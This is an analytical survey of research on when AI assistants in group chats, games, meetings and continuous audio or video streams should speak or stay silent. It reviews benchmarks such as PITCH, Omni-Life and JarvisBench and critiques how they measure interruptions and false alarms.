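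*Duplex-MPE* tests eight systems, including Kyutai's reinforcement-trained Moshi, in conversations with three or four people. The table covers scenarios in which someone eventually asks the assistant for help by name. It shows how often each model began a new reply to that request and how often it stayed silent when it should have.

| System | Began a new reply to a request | Stayed silent when it should |
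|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 63.4% | 27.5% |
| Moshi after reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 47.5% |
| PersonaPlex | 75.6% | 4.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 94.8% | 92.7% |

If the benchmark's plain Moshi is the same variant that Kyutai trained, reinforcement learning helped on both counts. Learning to wait through one person's pauses may have carried over to conversations among several people. But the trained model still spoke at more than half of the moments that called for silence. When someone else settled the question it was still answering aloud, it stopped and stayed silent in only 5.6% of cases, compared with 19.0% for plain Moshi. Kyutai's reward for interruptions measures how soon the model speaks after the user has finished interrupting, and does not directly reward stopping.

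A reward for leaving a turn to others would need different training segments. Recorded meetings contain many questions addressed to a named participant, and next-speaker labels are most reliable for these. A developer could reward silence from everyone else until the named person has answered. The training data would also need enough requests addressed to the model, or the model could again learn never to speak. MiniCPM-o's scores show that an open model can reply when asked and stay quiet otherwise, although only 45% of its answers were correct.

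## Judgments of participants and trials in live groups

Transcripts don't record when people would have welcomed a message that nobody sent, so researchers have to ask the participants. Wang and colleagues did this for PITCH, a benchmark they published in October 2026. Other teams have put agents into live chats, games and work sessions and studied how people reacted.

### How PITCH collects its judgments

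PITCH is based on 35 unscripted text chats among 89 people, many of them recruited through universities. Each session had four phases. A group of two to four people first chatted for 15 to 25 minutes, either about a research question or to plan a trip or an event. They then reread the transcript and wrote factual messages that could have helped them, with optional search and AI drafting tools. One such message was that trains from Boston to New York run often and take about three and a half hours.

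In the third phase, group members judged each message independently. They marked the turn it should ideally follow and the window of turns in which it would be acceptable, or chose "do not surface" if it shouldn't appear at all. In the last phase, they saw one another's choices and could revise their own. The study produced 384 candidate messages and 1,091 judgments, only 44 of which were "do not surface".

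Because the message is fixed, the benchmark tests timing separately from an assistant's ability to find something worth saying. A language model removed phrases such as "as Bob noted" that would have revealed where in the conversation a message belonged.

### Disagreement about the best moment

The participants often disagreed about the ideal turn. All the judges of a message chose the same turn for only 30% of the messages. The ideal turns lay within two turns of each other for 54% of the messages, but were at least 19 turns apart for one message in ten. The judges agreed much more on which turns were acceptable. For 77% of the messages, at least one turn fell inside every judge's window, and these shared windows had a median width of three turns.

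Wang and colleagues found that people tended to agree on where to place a message when it had a clear anchor in the chat, such as a direct question about the cost of a bus fare. They disagreed more when the message could be useful at several points. Some participants placed a suggestion about snacks where food first came up, and others placed it where the group returned to the subject much later. Similarly, in the friends' chat, Ben might want the correction about the museum as soon as Chloe suggests Monday, while Ana might prefer to finish talking about Sunday first. Both would accept it at any time before they book their trains.

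Next-speaker labels and most synthetic benchmarks allow only one right answer at each point, so they would count many acceptable choices as errors. PITCH instead checks a model's choice against every participant's ideal turn and window.

However, the agreement isn't entirely independent. When participants reviewed their judgments in the last phase, they kept 85% of their ideal turns. Even so, the average share of other group members who had chosen the same ideal turn rose from 31.3% to 40.6%, and the share whose window included that turn rose from 67.7% to 76.1%. People may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have gone along with the others.

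### Choosing with hindsight and deciding live

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations, running most models both with and without extended reasoning. In the easiest condition, a model reads the whole transcript and picks one turn for the message. In the live condition, it reads the chat turn by turn and decides after each turn whether to send the message now, and its first "yes" is final. An intermediate condition works the same way but lets the model see five turns ahead. The researchers also recruited people online, from outside the groups, to do the live task.

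| Who chose, and how | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell in someone's window | Fell in a window that everyone shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, live with five turns of foresight | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Outside people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Given the whole transcript, models are about as good as the participants at choosing when to speak. The average model placement was acceptable to 76.8% of the group, compared with 76.1% for a participant's placement.

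When deciding live, the models sent the message too early in 46.4% of cases, before any participant's window had opened, and too late in only 1.0%, after every window had closed. On average, the models sent the message about a quarter of the way through the conversation, while participants placed it about halfway through.

The rule that the first "yes" is final makes early errors much more likely than late ones. A model can be late only if it has said "no" at every turn until all the windows have closed, whereas a single mistaken "yes" makes it early for good. Suppose the first window opens at turn 23, and at each of the 22 turns before that, the model wrongly says "yes" with a probability of 2.8%. The chance that it sends the message too early is then

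1 − 0.972²² ≈ 46%,

which is the rate that Wang and colleagues observed. A model doesn't have to be eager to speak at any particular turn to get this result. Small errors simply add up, as they do for a speech model that makes 750 decisions a minute. Requiring a more confident "yes" would reduce the early errors, and there is plenty of room to do so when only 1.0% of placements are late. But the published results cover only the final decisions, so we can't tell how many placements a stricter threshold would move into the windows.

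Seeing five turns ahead helped very little. When live models sent a message before the ideal turn, they were 15 turns early on average, so the better moment was often more than five turns away.

The outside people also often spoke early, in 39.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that these people did better than the models, but the gap on ideal turns is under five percentage points. The paper gives the number of human placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and with either number the gap could be due to chance. The figure for models is also an average over very different systems. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched someone's ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the outside people, while gpt-oss-120b with reasoning did so 6.2% of the time.

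The live condition also produced the finding that 92.8% of the models' justifications for speaking cite only relevance. About six of the 4,349 justifications weighed waiting, but this may understate how often the models considered it, because the sample contains only decisions to send and omits cases in which a model considered waiting and then waited. The 92.8% is better evidence of a problem, since a message can fit the current turn and still fit a later one better.

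### What the judgments leave out

PITCH tests when to send a message much more than whether to send it. Only 4% of the judgments were "do not surface". People who wrote a message presumably wanted it to appear, but even if the other members made all 44 refusals, they rejected only 6% of what they saw. The prompt for the whole-transcript condition doesn't offer refusal as an answer. The benchmark does penalise permanent silence, since a model that never spoke would fail almost every case, but it contains too few unwanted messages to test whether a model would hold one back.

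Participants also judged each message as if it were the only one. Conversations have 11 such messages on average, with a median length of 67 words, compared with 10 words for the median turn in the chats. An assistant that posted all 11 would add more than 700 words, roughly as much as the people wrote themselves, and would dominate the chat even if each message were welcome and came at its ideal moment. The messages' length may also have affected when participants wanted them, since a paragraph interrupts a quick exchange more than a one-line correction does.

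The other large limitation is hindsight. The participants chose the ideal turn knowing how the conversation had gone, which a live assistant never knows. Also, no one experienced the message as an interruption. If it had appeared, the conversation might have gone differently, and the judgments can't show whether it would have gone better.

### Inner Thoughts

Relevance is only one of the reasons people speak or hold back. For *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 24 people chat on Slack in groups of three. The participants then went through each conversation message by message, explaining what they had wanted to say and why they had or hadn't said it. The researchers sorted the reasons into eight kinds. Relevance was the most common, with 77 of 256 mentions (30%). People also stayed silent because someone else seemed about to speak, because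 others had already made the point, or because they wanted to leave room for quieter members.

Liu and colleagues built these considerations into a five-step procedure called Inner Thoughts, which gives an agent private thoughts before it decides whether to speak.

1. *Trigger.* Someone posts a message, or nobody posts for ten seconds.
2. *Retrieval.* The software looks for memories and earlier thoughts that resemble the latest message.
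3. *Thought formation.* A language model writes several short thoughts, some of them quick reactions and others based on the retrieved material.
4. *Evaluation.* The model considers reasons for and against voicing each thought, then rates the motivation to voice it from 1 to 5.
5. *Participation.* The agent voices its best thought or stays silent.

The last step depends on whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it replies with its highest-rated thought. If anyone may speak, the agent speaks only when a thought's score reaches a threshold. If the turn belongs to someone else, the score must reach a higher threshold for interrupting. When no thought qualifies in an open turn, the agent still posts a quick reaction with a probability that the developer sets.

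In this design, the agent forms a thought before deciding whether to speak, whereas models usually decide before they have any words. In the friends' chat, the agent would think of the museum being closed on Mondays and then judge whether to mention it. It can also save a thought for later, as in one example where an agent kept quiet about its morning run until the others began to discuss the weather. This is a simple form of waiting, although the agent doesn't estimate whether a better moment is coming.

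The score combines the model's ratings with the time since the agent last spoke:

score = (sum of s × p(s) over the ratings s from 1 to 5) × 1.02ⁿ,

where p(s) is the probability the model gives to rating s, and n is the number of steps since the agent's last contribution. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability to a rating of 3, 40% to a 4 and 10% to a 5. The sum is 3.6, which is below 4.09, the threshold for the quietest agent in the user study. After seven steps of silence, the factor is 1.15 and the score is 4.1, so the agent would voice the same thought.

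The factor prevents the agent from staying silent forever, but it also penalises correct silence. After 37 steps, even a thought that deserves a score of only 2 would reach the threshold. An assistant that had rightly stayed quiet for a long time while the friends talked would eventually speak just because it had been quiet.

#### Two evaluations of Inner Thoughts

Ten evaluators watched pairs of simulated chats, each among four AI agents, and preferred the chat that used Inner Thoughts in 82% of comparisons. The other chat in each pair used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict who would speak next and wrote the messages from fixed character descriptions. The two methods therefore differed in what the agents said as well as when they said it. No humans took part in the chats, so the comparison could not show whether participants would feel interrupted.

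Liu and colleagues chose simulations partly because people in their pilot studies had trouble judging an agent's timing in casual chat and paid more attention to what it said and how it said it. Preference studies in general have this problem, because someone who likes an agent's messages may rate its timing highly without having noticed when the agent spoke.

In a second study, six pairs of people each had three ten-minute chats on Slack with differently configured agents. One agent talked almost constantly, one contributed whenever it had something relevant, and one spoke only when its motivation was high. Six participants liked the middle setting best, four preferred the talkative agent and two preferred the quiet one. Seven of the 12 liked the quiet agent least, and some complained that it seemed uninterested unless they addressed it.

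Participants in this setting therefore preferred an agent that spoke too much to one that spoke too little. But the differences between agents were small enough that participants correctly identified the middle one only half the time, and most of their ratings did not differ significantly between agents. Two people who have to keep a casual chat going for ten minutes probably also leave more room for another speaker than most groups do.

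### Games in which timing has consequences

In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players. Each round, the players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. Talking too much or too little can look suspicious, so players have more reason to care about timing than they would in a chat about hobbies, where a badly timed remark does no harm.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) added an AI player to 21 text games with a total of 64 people. The agent used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and had two parts. A *scheduler* repeatedly read the chat and decided whether to wait or send a message, and a *generator* wrote the messages. The software then delayed each message by one second per word to imitate typing.

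The agent sent 4.28 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for a human player, and the intervals between its messages also resembled those of people. The counts are similar partly because the software steered the agent towards an equal share of the messages. With n players left, it prompted the agent to talk if it had sent less than 1/n of the messages, and to let the others have their turn if it had sent more. The experiment therefore shows that prompting can keep a small model close to a quota, but provides less evidence about whether the model chose good moments to speak.

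The players knew that one of them was an AI, and 59.6% identified it correctly after the game. That is about four times the rate expected from random guessing, which would be right only about 15% of the time with about eight players in a game. Eckhaus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the agent blended in fairly well. The agent's wording may have helped players identify it, since its messages averaged 10.7 words and people's averaged 4.2. Players rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 and its similarity to a human 2.6.

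The agent won about as often as people did. The most talkative player in a discussion was the most likely to be voted out, which suggests that talking too much hurt a player's chances. But suspicion could instead have made players talk more, because they had to defend themselves.

A game like this has the advantage that other people respond to the agent's silences as well as its messages. But an agent in Mafia succeeds by passing for an ordinary player, and players each send about an equal share of the messages. An assistant helping a group plan a weekend has no reason to send an equal share.

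#### Private thoughts in Werewolf

The scheduler in *Time to Talk* decides whether to speak before a message is written. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest trying the reverse, writing the message first and then deciding whether to send it. *Beyond What to Say* did so in October 2026 by adapting Inner Thoughts to Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. The study's agents rate their thoughts by the usual conversational criteria and also consider whether voicing them would help their team or reveal a secret. In an open turn, an agent speaks if a thought scores at least 4.0, and it needs 4.3 to interrupt. Each agent may speak only four times a day.

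Ten people watched recordings of 60 games played entirely by AI agents. In half the games, the agents used the new method. In the other half, they followed a simple rule: speak when addressed, stay silent when someone else is addressed, and speak with a probability of 30% when anyone may speak. The new method scored 3.9 out of 7 for appropriate turn-taking, compared with 3.3 for the rule. It also scored higher on the other five ratings, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people preferred the simple rule overall, three preferred the new method, and three had no preference.

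The comments suggest a reason for this weak result. Viewers most often criticised the new agents for not answering when someone asked them a question. The simple rule also produced long silences. The new agents make five calls to a language model for each decision, compared with two for the simple rule, and the researchers suspect that the delay made them miss their chance to speak. An agent that is addressed by name should therefore probably skip most of this deliberation.

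### Letting a group control the agent

Work groups have less patience with a talkative agent than pairs chatting about hobbies do. In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called Koala in Slack brainstorming sessions with six groups of three IBM colleagues. Each group had three minutes to brainstorm on each of three topics, such as how to improve hybrid meetings. They worked first without Koala, then with a version that spoke only when addressed, and then with a proactive version.

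The proactive version drafted a reply to a message, rated the draft's value from 0 to 100, and posted it if the rating was high enough. Fixed rules made it reply when a message named it and stay silent when a message named someone else, because the model could not reliably tell who a message was for.

Nobody preferred to work without Koala, but 13 of the 18 participants liked it best when it spoke only on request. People in all six groups found the proactive version distracting. One complained that Koala "dominated the conversation", and another felt that the group was competing with Koala and losing, because its answers always came first. Some asked it to stop, including one who wrote, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?"

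Koala produced 73% of the ideas in the sessions it took part in, but only a third of the ideas that the groups chose as their best. It was useful, but most of its ideas weren't chosen, and people had to read all of them while trying to think.

This seems to contradict the study by Liu and colleagues, in which the quietest agent was the least popular, but the two situations were very different. Koala posted long lists of ideas to three people with three minutes to think, while the Slack agent joined a leisurely chat. Koala also ran on Llama 2, an older model that sometimes misreported what the group had said. Because every group used the proactive version last, fatigue or comparison with the previous round could also have affected their preference. Together, the studies give developers no reason to believe that one level of talkativeness will suit every group.

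#### A control panel for Koala

Houde and colleagues responded by letting the groups control how Koala contributed. A new version, Koala II, had a settings panel that any member could open at any time. Members could turn unprompted contributions on or off and set the minimum rating for posting a draft at 50, 75 or 90. They could also have Koala reply in a side thread or shorten messages of more than 1,000 characters.

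Changing the threshold, or the logit bias that developers can apply to a silence token, reduces either interruptions or missed contributions but increases the other. Threads and shorter messages instead reduce the harm of an interruption, C_I. If a message appears where people can easily ignore it, an assistant can reasonably speak at a lower probability of being wanted.

Nine months after the first study, 14 of the original participants tried the new version. They found Koala's contributions better timed and more relevant than before. They also found the controls very useful, though they wanted more of them. The researchers had also replaced the model and rewritten the prompt, so the controls may have contributed little to the improvement in timing.

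A shared control also does not settle whose preference to follow. In PITCH, members of the same group often wanted a message at different times, and Koala's settings applied to everyone. *ChatMuse* (2026), a study of an assistant for small groups talking in person, likewise concludes that a constant level of initiative may not suit all users, and that the level may need to change as the conversation develops.

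People can ask the agent to wait instead of using a panel, but they find this socially awkward. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an agent that took part in three different ways. When it joined as an equal and they had no buttons to control it, they had to manage it by talking to it. One person said "Hold up, Lisa" and promised it a turn later. How much people restrained the agent depended partly on how polite and helpful they found it. A pleasant manner may therefore make unwanted contributions harder to stop, and an assistant shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a sign that people want more.

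When the pairs could instead keep the agent out of the conversation, they often developed their own ideas first and then invited it to work with them. This suits brainstorming well, but it would not help the three friends, who don't know they need to ask about the museum.

### Whether the group does better

Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, measured results instead of preferences, because people may dislike an interruption that improves their decision or enjoy an agent that makes no difference. Teams of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to forecast a game in a text chat. For each game, half of the teams had an agent that looked for gaps in the discussion and searched the web for facts to fill them. Teams alternated between having the agent and not having it from one game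 to the next.

The agent used a timing rule that weighed how urgently the group needed information, as rated by a language model, against how much conversation had passed since the agent last spoke. It could answer a direct question quickly but had to wait for an opening to share background facts.

With the agent, teams picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without it, and their average forecasting error fell by 25%. The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of total runs. The evidence for the benefit is moderate. The reduction in error was significant for the winner forecasts alone (p = 0.006), but not for both kinds of forecast together (p = 0.073). Three of the four researchers also work for the agent's vendor, Unanimous AI.

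Unlike Koala, the agent did not crowd people out. It posted 0.59 messages a minute, slightly fewer than the average person, and people posted 0.66 a minute whether it was there or not. This shows that an unprompted agent can contribute regularly without making people write less.

The trial can't show how much the timing rule mattered, though, because teams without the agent also lacked its web searches. The facts might have helped just as much at arbitrary moments. Testing this would require giving some teams an agent that posts equally useful facts at random times, and others an agent that answers only when asked.

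## Experiments with assistants that monitor a continuous stream

An assistant in a group chat decides whether to speak when somebody posts a message, but one in an earpiece, a pair of glasses or a kitchen speaker may have no conversation to join. It takes in sound, and sometimes images, continuously for hours, and may have only a couple of things worth saying all day.

Suppose a deaf man asks his phone to tell him if the smoke alarm goes off. A model that decides every 0.4 seconds whether to alert him must choose silence about 144,000 times in a 16-hour day, with no sentence endings to mark when it should consider speaking. If the alarm does sound, it may continue for ten minutes, or 1,500 decision points. He wants only one alert, at the first of these. Researchers call suppressing repeated alerts about one event *de-duplication*. A group-chat assistant seldom needs it because each message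 is new.

As with full-duplex speech, even a very low rate of false interruptions per decision can produce many false alerts a day. The number of false alarms per hour would better describe a user's experience, but few studies report it.

### Listening for what the user has asked for

*I'll Keep an Ear Out* (Yadav, Shrivastava and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an assistant designed with deaf and hard-of-hearing users in mind. The user tells it once what to listen for, such as a barking dog. The method, Interrupt and Silent Modeling, adds two tokens to an existing audio model, one that starts an alert and one that means silence. The researchers trained the model on four kinds of situation.

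| State | Sound in the current window | Earlier alert on record | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Irrelevant, then relevant | No | Alert |
| Sustained relevance | Relevant throughout | No | Alert |
| Irrelevance | Irrelevant | Makes no difference | Silence |
| De-duplication | Relevant | Yes | Silence |

Sustained relevance covers the case where the model missed the start of the barking and the audio now contains only barking. A de-duplication case can have identical audio. Only a written note of the earlier alert distinguishes the two, so a model without that history could not get both right. The training data contained equal numbers of alerts and silences, much like the balanced batches that Nama and colleagues used to prevent collapse to silence.

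The tests compared this model with an untrained version and one trained only to classify sounds. ESC-50 consists of clean five-second clips of 50 kinds of sound. Epic-Sounds contains noisy kitchen recordings, which none of the versions had been trained on.

| Test and model | Alert at onset | Alert during sustained sound | Silence for irrelevant sound | Silence after an earlier alert | Interrupt F1 |
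|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, untrained | 100.0% | 99.8% | 59.9% | 0.2% | 74.1% |
| ESC-50, classification only | 98.1% | 89.9% | 98.1% | 10.1% | 79.8% |
| ESC-50, four states | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Kitchen, untrained | 98.3% | 100.0% | 3.9% | Not tested | 66.9% |
| Kitchen, classification only | 50.2% | 76.5% | 96.1% | Not tested | 65.2% |
| Kitchen, four states | 96.7% | 41.2% | 10.1% | Not tested | 67.5% |

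The model was nearly perfect on the clean clips. De-duplication rose from 10.1% to 100%, which is good evidence that a model can learn to use its own record of alerts.

In the kitchen, the trained model raised an alert for 90% of the irrelevant sounds, which its F1 score doesn't reflect. The reported precision implies equal numbers of onset and irrelevant cases, so a program that always raised an alert would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, less than a point below the trained model's. The model's balanced accuracy on onset and irrelevant cases was 53%, compared with 73% for the version that had only learned to classify sounds. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless describe their model as the only one that detects onsets well without triggering too often. They attribute its weak results in the kitchen to the clean training clips, which is plausible, and expect more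 varied audio to help.

The four states also don't distinguish a new event from a repeat of one already reported. If another dog barks an hour after the first, the user presumably wants a new alert, but the model has learned to stay silent when a sound is relevant and an earlier alert is on record. A false alert could cause the same problem. If the model has reported a slammed drawer as a bark, it may treat the first real bark as a repeat.

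### Letting the model decide which sounds matter

*Audio Interaction Model* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Audio-Interaction, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to converse, translate and transcribe. It was also trained to speak up unasked when it hears something like breaking glass, even if the user hasn't named the sound in advance.

The model repeats a loop for every 0.4 seconds of audio. It first adds the new sound to its record of the scene (*perceive*). It then outputs a token for silence or a token for response (*decide*), and writes a reply only after the response token (*respond*). New audio goes into a queue while the model is writing, so none is lost. But the model makes no new decision until it has finished the text, so it can't respond to a smoke alarm that starts mid-reply until then.

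Existing audio datasets mostly contain short clips with a question and an answer, so the researchers generated longer scenes in three stages:

1. A language model received unrelated sound descriptions and planned a plausible scene with 3 to 15 events.
2. It wrote a search query for each event, along with a description for a sound generator.
3. The software searched for a matching recording and checked up to three candidates. If none fitted, the generator made the sound.

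The software also smoothed the joins between clips, because a model could otherwise learn that an audible cut comes just before something important. Leaving out this step made the model's decisions to respond seven points less accurate. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 302,000 hours, although its breakdown by task adds up to 66,700. The length of each stream matters more for learning silence, and the training settings cap it at 24 seconds, so the model has only practised waiting for seconds at a time.

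#### Does the loss keep silence from dominating?

The training loss has two terms:

loss = text loss + λ × control loss.

The text loss measures errors in the words of a reply, and the control loss measures errors in deciding whether to respond or stay silent. The researchers set λ to 1. Doubling it improved the decisions by only 0.2 points and slightly reduced the model's understanding of audio.

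This separation controls how much timing counts relative to wording. Silence can still dominate the timing decisions, because the formula weights every control token equally. In a 24-second stream with two responses, 58 of the 60 control tokens mean silence. The crowded scenes probably do more than the loss to keep the model from learning to stay silent all the time.

The Decoder's *New open-source voice model listens nonstop and decides every 0.4 seconds* reports that the model kept responding to sounds that didn't matter. Xie and colleagues therefore added training examples of harmless sounds with silence as the right answer. A language model chose these by a strict rule that allowed a response only to acute physical distress, severe weather or another natural hazard, signs of fire or equipment damage, and other safety signals. The researchers discarded borderline clips, which makes the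 labels cleaner but leaves the hardest decisions out of the training data.

#### Results on proactive responses

Their benchmark, Proactive-Sound-Bench, has 644 sound events, some of which call for help or a warning and some for silence. After training, Audio-Interaction was right about 61.2% of single events and 62.8% of events in a sequence, up from 41.0% and 29.3% for the model it started from, but it still made the wrong decision more than a third of the time. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 58.9% on both, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.0% and 50.8%.

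False alarms made up 59.8% of its errors, often in response to tearing paper, household appliances, drinking or sighing. The missed events included traffic alarms and natural hazards, among the sounds that most need a warning. The 59.8% share doesn't give a false interruption rate, which also depends on how many of the events were harmless. Xie and colleagues don't report the number of false alarms per hour.

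They also recorded about two hours of natural sound in homes, offices, stations and vehicles. Accuracy on these recordings was 58.9%, compared with 62.0% on matched synthetic scenes. The small difference suggests that the model didn't depend heavily on quirks of the generated audio.

### Hints in the ear

An assistant that speaks at the wrong moment does less harm if only one person can hear it, much as Koala did less harm when it replied in a side thread. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that listens to its wearer's conversations and whispers hints of one to three words, such as a name the wearer has forgotten.

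At each half-second of silence, a 1-billion-parameter model decides whether to give a hint. If so, an 8-billion-parameter model either writes the hint or cancels it by ending its output immediately. On generated dialogues, 73% to 76% of the smaller model's decisions to speak came at a turn where the script placed a hint, and it found 72% to 78% of the scripted hints. Both figures rose to about 90% when hints one turn early or late also counted as correct.

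In a test on 100 recorded mock job interviews with 1,324 turns, the models repeated themselves if they had no record of earlier hints.

| Small model's record of earlier hints | Large model trained to cancel hints | Decisions to give a hint | Hints given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 530 | 530 |
| No | Yes | 530 | 105 |
| Yes | No | 180 | 180 |
| Yes | Yes | 222 | 101 |

Either safeguard on its own removed most of the hints. Once the large model could cancel, the small model's memory hardly changed the number of hints, but it cut calls to the large model by more than half. A language-model judge rated the hints slightly higher with the memory (3.68 out of 5) than without it (3.38). Nobody in the recorded interviews heard a hint, so the rating doesn't show whether the hints would have helped or distracted anyone.

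Fifteen people then tried the assistant in live conversation. They had a few minutes to study a topic and then answered questions about it, most of them difficult. They got 37.0% right without help, 86.7% with LlamaPIE, and 88.9% when they could look things up with GPT-4o. They took 4.9 seconds to start answering with LlamaPIE and 13.4 seconds when they typed questions to GPT-4o. They also rated LlamaPIE much less disruptive than GPT-4o (2.4 against 4.7 out of 5). On average, they thought the number of hints was about right but would have liked slightly more.

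This is strong evidence that unprompted hints can help somebody who is struggling to remember. But the researchers designed the conversations to contain such moments, and LlamaPIE spoke on a quarter of the turns. A wearer chatting with a neighbour would need far fewer hints and might be less forgiving of unnecessary ones.

### What video adds

Video can help show whether someone has finished speaking. *Beyond Words* (Liao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) presents MM-When2Speak, which uses video and audio of one person in a video call. Every half-second, it uses the last ten seconds to choose among silence, a full response and seven kinds of brief reaction, such as agreement or surprise. The labels come from what the other person in the recorded call did next. The table shows F1 scores on separate ten-second clips.

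| Input | Silence | Brief agreement | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and text | 33.3% | 32.4% | 34.5% |
| Video and text | 41.9% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Video, audio and text | 67.6% | 61.0% | 67.0% |

Adding video to audio and text doubled the score for silence. In one example, the words left it unclear whether the speaker had finished, but her mouth was still open in the last frame, and the model correctly stayed silent. The score fell by 26 points when the researchers removed the audio but kept the video.

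The results are much weaker on 20 complete videos, where precision and recall for silence were both only about a third. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the test as described. The videos contain about 5,400 half-second decisions and only 265 labelled reactions and responses, so silence is right about 95% of the time, and even choosing silence at random would give a precision of about 95%. Liao and colleagues may have scored a more balanced sample, in which case the false interruption rate over a whole call remains unknown.

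The model also transferred poorly to group meetings. When the researchers treated one participant as the assistant and merged the others into a single user, recall on audio and transcripts was between 8% and 11% for every label. Random guessing among nine labels would give about 11%.

### Interrupting the user for a working agent

The stream can also be a record of other software at work. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests an assistant, Jarvis, that stands between a user and one or more AI agents working on long tasks. Jarvis follows the agents' progress and must notice when they reach a decision that belongs to the user, such as a preference or an authorisation. It can then pause the work and ask one question, or let the agents carry on. If Jarvis stays silent when it should ask, an agent may guess and base the rest of its work on that guess.

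The benchmark has 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects in which several agents work together. A language model plays the user. With GPT-5.6-Sol as Jarvis, the quality of the work rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100 on the single-agent tasks and by 12.5 to 28.2 on the projects, depending on the working agent. Chen and Chen relate this gain to the demands on the user:

attention efficiency = (score with Jarvis − score without) / (100 × average number of questions).

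On the single-agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 59.0 to 83.1 while asking an average of 0.70 questions per task, an efficiency of 0.34.

An assistant can score high on efficiency while staying silent too often. On the projects, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the most efficient Jarvis, at 0.41, because it asked only 0.30 questions per project. It raised the score by 12.4 points, while GPT-5.6-Sol asked one question per project and raised it by 28.2. The researchers selected only tasks that contained a decision for the user to make, so DeepSeek V4-Pro must have missed that decision in at least 70% of the projects.

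Every task in the benchmark needs the user's input at some point, so the benchmark can't show whether Jarvis would leave the user alone during a task that needs none. An unnecessary question lowers the efficiency score, but Chen and Chen don't score it separately. The simulated user also never gets tired of questions.

### Help and silence in the same test

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that does include long stretches when the assistant has nothing to say. Its 400 videos, some real and some generated, show everyday situations. The assistant should step in at least once in 290 of them, for a total of 555 required interventions, and stay silent throughout the other 110. Some scenes come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether another person deals with a hazard before the assistant needs to mention it.

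A video counts as fully correct only if the assistant makes every required intervention in time, gets the content right and says nothing else.

| Assistant | Fully correct | Required interventions made | Silent videos kept silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.1% | 62.3% | 91.8% |
| MOSS-VL | 4.5% | 5.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.8% | 3.4% | 93.6% |
| Gander | 2.1% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
| JoyAI | 0% | 20.0% | 0% |

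None of the twelve configurations tested handled even 5% of the videos correctly. Gander was almost always silent. It stayed quiet in 109 of the 110 silent videos, but gave no reply at or after 93.5% of the moments that needed one. JoyAI made the most correct interventions by talking almost constantly. Its F1 score implies about 12,700 responses, of which 111 were correct.

When Hong and colleagues asked Gemini multiple-choice questions about what to say, it got 78.3% right, yet it made only 3.4% of the interventions by itself, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Lateness also explains little of the failure, since allowing ten more seconds raised the share of interventions by at most six percentage points. Reminding models of their task raised that share by up to 17 points, but added about 4.6 responses per minute in periods that called for silence.

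### From short clips to a whole day

Some of the only evidence from everyday life comes from an older kind of system. In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection*, Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier on phones from 2011 and 2013 to detect screaming and crying in two-second clips. They note that a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 15 minutes of false alarms a day. Volunteers then recorded their daily lives, and every alarm was false because none of the recordings contained a real scream.

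Over 182 hours with ten volunteers, the classifier raised 2,180 alarms, or 12 an hour. Many came in long runs, especially from one volunteer's music and television. The researchers therefore suppressed further alarms until the classifier had detected nothing for an hour, which cut the total to 55, about one every three hours. They concede that even this could become a nuisance. This rule would also suppress a real scream that followed a false alarm, and a television that kept triggering the classifier could leave its owner unprotected all evening.

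The newer tests contain far more events than those days did. The table compares them and, where possible, estimates false alarms from the reported error rates.

| Test | Moments that called for speech, per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, complete videos | 329 | Unknown |
| Yadav and colleagues, streams of clean sounds | 240 | About 4 |
| Chen and colleagues, generated dialogues for LlamaPIE | About 78 | About 18, or 5 if one turn early or late is acceptable |
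| Sharma and colleagues, daily life | 0 | 12, or 0.3 with the timer |

The estimate for Yadav and colleagues assumes one independent decision every five seconds and the 0.6% error rate on irrelevant ESC-50 clips. Over a 16-hour day, that comes to 69 false alarms. If λ is the number of real events per hour, R the share that the model detects and f the number of false alarms per hour, then

F1 = 2λR / (λ(1 + R) + f).

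With 240 events an hour, the F1 is 0.99. If the model had the same error rates but received only one relevant event an hour, its F1 would be 0.32. With two events a day, it would be 0.05, and the user would get two useful alerts and 69 false ones a day. Real errors come in clusters, and de-duplication would remove some of them, so the true number of false alerts could be much lower, but a score on short clips can't establish that.

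*PROVIA* (2026), a system that watches for mistakes in tasks such as cooking through a wearer's camera, reports results in a better way. It sets a limit of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 false alarm per minute of correct work and compares how many mistakes each method finds within that limit. Even the strictest limit allows six false alarms an hour. A cook might accept that for the length of a recipe, but it would add up to 96 over a 16-hour day.

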